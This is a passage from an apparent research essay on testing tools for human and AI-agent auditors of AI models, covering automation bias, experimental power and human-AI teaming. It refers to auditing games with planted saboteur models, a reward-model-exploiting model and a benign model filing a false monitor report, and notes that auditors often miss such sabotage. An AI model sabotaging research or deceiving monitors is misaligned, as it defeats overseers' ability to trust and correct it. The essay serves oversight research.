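Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it properly. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice on chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. It made no difference whether the advice appeared to come from an AI or a colleague, so the problem may be trust in advice generally rather than in machines. The comparison doesn't show how the physicians would have done without advice.

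Tufano's code reviewers behaved similarly to the people who could see the apartment-pricing formula. Warning those people about the unusual apartment removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula, so a tool for people can reduce the danger by flagging when its output is least reliable.

SHERLOC's poor diagnoses showed that agents can be just as trusting as people, but models vary widely in how often they recover from a misleading list of suspicious files.

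Engländer and colleagues suggest that training teaches agents to look for particular information and then act on what they asked for. This could explain why agents trust a tool's wrong diagnosis, which is part of the task, but ignore a correct solution in an unexplained file in their own folder. If they are right, where a tool puts its evidence matters a lot for an agent, because the same clue might go unused in a folder and be followed too readily in the instructions. People also respond to how evidence is presented, but they can more easily ask where it came from.

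### Which weaknesses are shared?

Some of these weaknesses affect both kinds of auditor, while others affect mainly one.

| Weakness | People | AI agents | Improvement in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping too soon | When a search is dull or targets are rare | Often, even with most of the budget left | Some keep improving for longer |
| Missing rare faults | Strong effect in visual searches | Can start afresh for each item | Unknown |
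| Handling long output | Takes too long to read | Quick to read, but may distract | Considerable |
| Missing faults outside the question | Yes | Yes | Varies by model |
| Seeing what they expect | Less than the models of 2025 | Often | Large for obvious patterns, small for subtle ones |
| Ignoring a clue they have read | No direct comparison | Often, in mid-range models | More reasoning helps |
| Following wrong advice | Yes | Yes | Varies by model |

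A tool is more likely to help both people and agents if it addresses a weakness they share. The best candidates are a second reader without a hypothesis, a list of differences between two versions, and a warning that a tool's output is unreliable in a particular case. These also take little work to build. A prompt that tells the auditor to continue mainly helps agents, while examples with known answers mainly help people, by keeping bored readers alert.

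However, people and AI agents that share a weakness may not benefit equally from the same fix. Radiologists and language models can both miss a danger that the question doesn't ask about, but the models in Shin's tests reported it almost every time when the question was open-ended. A broader question would help the radiologists only if they looked again, because their eyes had already passed over the gorilla.

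## How can a tool be tested for both kinds of auditor, and for the two working together?

If people and agents share a weakness, a tool that addresses it may help both, but only an experiment can show whether it does. The most direct experiment has four groups: people with the tool, people without it, agents with it and agents without it, all auditing the same targets. If their success rates are $H_1$, $H_0$, $A_1$ and $A_0$, the quantity of interest is the human uplift minus the agent uplift:

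$$D = (H_1 - H_0) - (A_1 - A_0)$$

Suppose the tool takes people from 50% to 65% and agents from 30% to 60%. Then $D$ is −15 points, so the tool helps both but helps agents twice as much. A team that only wants to know whether the tool helps people can leave out the agents, but it needs all four groups to learn whether agents' results would have been a good guide to people's results.

The experiment compares each kind of auditor with and without the tool, so people and agents can have different budgets. A person might have 90 minutes and an agent 25,000 tokens. But each budget must be the same in both conditions, and reading the tool's output must count towards it.

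The researchers should also tune the agent on different targets from those in the test. Marks points out that if someone knows a test includes a model that sabotages its successor's training, they might accidentally write instructions that steer the agent towards that idea.

Some studies already contain parts of this design. In *WorldAuditBench* (2026), about ten computer science PhD students and five AI models audited the same 3D environments with the same instructions, and one AI judge marked all their reports against the same criteria. The study compared people with models, but it didn't compare auditors with and without a tool. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a tool that answers questions about AI-generated research, and a study in which machine-learning researchers looked for planted errors in a paper. All of them had the same paper and code, but some had the tool and the others could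 not use any AI, so the study can't separate the benefit of this tool from that of an ordinary chatbot.

### How many audits would it take?

The uncertainty in $D$ combines the uncertainties of all four success rates. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the variance of such a difference is the sum of one term per group. For success rates with $n$ independent audits in each group, this is

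$$\text{var}(D) = \sum_{\text{four groups}} \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

If every success rate is near one half, each term is $0.25/n$ and the standard error of $D$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a difference of 20 points,

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{0.20}\right)^2 = 196$$

The experiment therefore needs 784 audits, 392 of them by people. Detecting a human uplift of 20 points takes a quarter as many: 196 audits, half with the tool and half without. *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) derives the same factor of four for trials that test whether a drug works better in patients with a particular biomarker. The problem is old in medicine, and *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes the statistician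 Neyman, who called such differences in effect "practically undetectable".

Running more agent audits can reduce the number of human audits needed. If each agent group makes 2,000 audits, the agent groups add almost nothing to the variance, and about 103 audits in each human group are enough. At 90 minutes each, the human audits would still take around 310 hours of skilled work in total. Simulated users could rule out hopeless versions of a tool before the human audits begin.

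*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) collected 104 human audits from 25 people, which gives a sense of what is feasible. If half of those audits had used a tool and half had not, the smallest detectable difference would be about 27 percentage points, even with unlimited agent runs. The true minimum would be higher because the audits were not independent. Some people did as many as ten, and a skilled auditor tends to do well with or without a tool.

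One remedy is to have each person work both with and without the tool, so that differences in skill largely cancel out. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, each of 71 students spent 12 minutes attacking a shopping assistant alone and 12 minutes with help from AI agents, and about half had the help first. However, people may learn from the tool and still benefit when they later work without it. When students had AI help, 12.9% of the attacks they wrote themselves succeeded, compared with 4.4% when they worked alone. They may have picked up ideas from the agents' suggestions. If so, students who had the help first would also do better alone, and the experiment would underestimate the uplift.

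Finding no significant difference would not prove transfer. With 196 audits in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends 14 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the experiment would probably miss it if a tool helped agents 10 points more than people.

### Finding enough targets

People can't replay an auditing game, so each of their audits needs a new target. A suite of models partly solves this problem. Shenoy and colleagues used ten research projects and never gave anyone two versions of the same one. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 planted behaviours, so a person could do at most 14 audits without repeating a behaviour. They might also start to guess what kinds of behaviour the designers tend to plant.

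A larger suite also makes the result more general. Tools often work on some targets and not on others, so an average over a few targets depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. Suppose the difference in uplift varies between targets with a standard deviation of 30 points. With ten targets, this variation alone gives a standard error of 9.5 points ($30/\sqrt{10}$), however many times people and agents audit each one. Fifty targets would reduce it to 4.2 points.

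Good targets take a lot of work to build, though. Marks estimates that the model that exploits its reward model took 8 to 12 person-months. About 30% of that time probably went into developing and testing the method of training on synthetic documents, which researchers can now reuse. He guessed in 2025 that he could make another model of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 person-months. At that rate, ten would take 15 to 30 person-months, far more than the two person-months or so of human auditing in the example above. AI agents can now do much more of the programming, so building a target may take less time than it did then. Simpler targets that share a training recipe, like those in AuditBench, should also take less time.

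### Percentage points or odds?

Even with perfect data, whether a tool seems to help one auditor more than another can depend on how researchers measure uplift. Suppose a tool doubles every auditor's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A weak auditor's success rate rises from 5% to about 9.5%, and a stronger auditor's rises from 50% to about 67%. The uplift is equal when measured in odds, but in percentage points it is about 4.5 for the weak auditor and 17 for the stronger one.

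Tools can rank differently on the two scales. In AuditBench, scaffolded text completion raised agents' success from 35.5% to 58.0%, a gain of 22.5 points that multiplied the odds by 2.5. In the shopping-assistant study, AI help raised the share of successful attacks from 4.4% to 16.5%, a gain of only 12 points, but multiplied the odds by 4.2. The tasks are too different for a real comparison, but if someone made one, the choice of scale would determine which tool looked more helpful.

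Comparing odds can also make the same improvement look larger for one auditor than for the other. In the earlier example of an audit as a series of probes, tripling each probe's chance of surfacing evidence multiplies the agent's odds of success by 3.2 and the person's by 9.5. Under the formula behind that example, the two effects are about equal when measured by $-\ln(1-P)$, where $P$ is the success rate, because the tool roughly triples this quantity for both.

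Percentage points are best for deciding whether a tool is worth using, since they show how many more faults auditors would find with it. To predict how a tool would work for a different auditor, researchers would want a scale on which the tool's effect stays constant, but they don't know which scale that is. They should choose a scale before they see the results and publish all four success rates so that others can try other scales.

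Very hard targets make a tool's benefit difficult to measure on any scale. In the shopping-assistant study, 35 of the 71 students had no successful attacks with or without help, so their results provide little information about how useful the help was. Researchers could try out the targets beforehand and drop those that nearly everyone fails or nearly everyone solves.

### Audits by a person with an agent

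Many audits involve a person and an agent working together, so testing a tool with each of them alone is not enough. Researchers also need to compare the pair with the person alone, to see what the agent adds, and with the agent alone, to see what the person adds.

Anthropic made the second comparison in its sabotage game of January 2026. Using an agent with the same settings as in Anthropic's real audits, Sam Bowman classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do one time in 32. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two benign models. One benign model had filed a plainly false report while acting as a monitor, but Bowman found no other clear examples of sabotage by it and still rated it below 50%.

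The agent alone exposed only one saboteur, so Bowman clearly added something. How much the agent contributed is unknown because no one attempted the task without it. Treutlein and colleagues expect the task to be much harder when a model's sabotage looks like honest mistakes. Auditors might then have to compare the model's average performance across many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their agents do effectively.

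The shopping-assistant study made the first comparison. Students' average success rate rose from 4.0% alone to 14.2% with AI help, and they tried a wider range of attacks. More worryingly, they judged the results much as the AI did. One agent reported a failure in 275 of 310 replies, although the study counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful. Students recorded the same type of failure as the agent in 264 of those 275 cases. They also submitted 150 of another agent's 160 draft reports unchanged. So the help probably produced more real findings and more false alarms, and a success rate counts only the real findings.

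Shenoy and colleagues set a harder task. A researcher carried out AI safety projects from scratch, some honestly and some with deliberate flaws that led to a wrong conclusion. Auditors had 90 minutes to examine one project, with a full record of it and two audits of it written by Claude Opus 4.8. They could also use other AI models and run experiments.

The auditors did little better than chance. A sabotaged project received a higher suspicion rating than an honest one about 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The auditors fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws. Extra effort helped little, if at all. The first figure was 51% after 30 minutes, and the rise to 59% could be chance.

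The best AI models probably did better without a person. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws even though it couldn't run experiments. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison isn't quite fair to people because Fable 5.1 was newer than any model they could use. Everyone received the Opus audits, so the study can't show whether those audits helped.

People and models noticed different things. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two flaws that no person identified even partially, and people fully identified one that every model missed. With half credit for partial answers, the average human audit scored 22%, while the best answers from all the human audits of each project, taken together, scored 47%. But to combine answers this way, somebody would have to recognise the right ones among the wrong ones, which was also difficult for Anthropic's coordinating agent.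 A tool that helped people compare and test rival explanations might therefore be more useful than another AI audit.

### When does working together help?

Experiments in other fields suggest that the result of pairing people with AI depends on which of them is better at the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone.

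The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. In one pair of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, an AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

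The sabotage game fits this pattern if Bowman was better than the agent at weighing the evidence. The research projects may be the opposite case, in which a person's final decision could worsen a strong AI auditor's results. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, and the AI involved is now old, so the averages may not apply to current agents.

Practice with feedback may help people and AI work better together. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They found that only ten included conditions in which people learned whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations and got feedback, the combination did 0.30 better than the better of the two alone, although the uncertainty range includes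 zero. When they saw explanations without feedback, it did 0.31 worse. No study varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain these results.

Auditing games can give auditors feedback that real audits don't. A company could let its auditors practise on planted faults with the agent they will later use, and tell them each time whether the agent was right. This doesn't guarantee success, since the people who audited the research projects also received the answer after each audit.

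### Evidence or verdicts?

Another way to make people and AI work well together is to give people only the cases where they are better. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having people and an AI checker judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using people's answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

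The researchers then tested nine kinds of AI help on those 280 sentences. Individual people were right 67.3% of the time without help. Only one kind of help significantly improved their accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. It showed them the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict.

Verdicts with reasoning were more persuasive, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. People who saw only the evidence did better than people without help when the AI was right (79%) and no worse when it was wrong. Showing people two AI arguments, one for each answer, did not help, perhaps because the arguments were so long that people ignored them.

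The advantage of evidence is not firmly established, because with nine comparisons, one result this strong could easily arise by chance. In a further round, majority votes from people with the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, but some of these people had already practised the task. Practice mattered a lot, since people without help were right 75.1% of the time on the full set of sentences in the first round and 82.7% in a later round. By then, the evidence no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and adding the AI's verdict and confidence made people less accurate. A tool that helps novices in a test could therefore hinder experienced auditors.

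These results are a reason for an investigative tool to show the suspicious passage before any label such as "probably sabotage". Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. But deciding whether one sentence is true is much simpler than auditing, and Bowman's scores, which are a kind of verdict, led him to the right transcripts. A tool can use scores to choose what a person reads first and still hide each transcript's score while the person judges it.

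### One tool, two versions

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, from 2025, gives advice based on repeated tests of the company's own tools. It recommends a few tools with distinct purposes, because too many distract agents. A tool should search an address book instead of returning every contact, use plain names instead of long identification codes, and respond to a mistake by explaining how to correct it. Anthropic says the tools that suit agents best are also "surprisingly intuitive" for people. It doesn't report any measurements of this, but the claim seems plausible for these features, and one version of a tool should work for both agents and people.

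The two kinds of auditor can handle different lengths of output. By default, Anthropic's coding agent accepts up to 25,000 tokens from a tool at once. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a person would need about 78 minutes of a 90-minute audit to read that much. Anthropic suggests letting the agent choose between a detailed and a concise response, and in its example the concise one is about a third as long. A person would probably need a much shorter summary, with links to the original passages so they can check it.

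Agents and people also need different help with deciding when to use a tool. A person needs to learn only once what the tool is for and how persistently to use it. An agent that starts afresh reads the tool's description every time, so the description should explain both. Anthropic recommends writing it as if for a new colleague.

The version for people may also have to support a decision about the model. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, four professionals who evaluate AI systems reviewed the students' audits. They wanted to see what the auditors had tested as well as what had failed, and to repeat successful attacks after a fix. One complained that finding the success rates meant "a lot of rows to click into". An agent could read all those rows at once, but it would still need the records of unsuccessful attacks to know what remained untested.

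If people and agents use different versions of a tool, a difference in their uplift could come from the version instead of the auditor. Giving both versions to both kinds of auditor would separate the two explanations but require six groups instead of four. A simpler first step is to also give agents the summary meant for people. If they do as well with it as with the full output, the summary has probably kept the important evidence, and the researchers can reserve the human audits for testing whether people notice that evidence.
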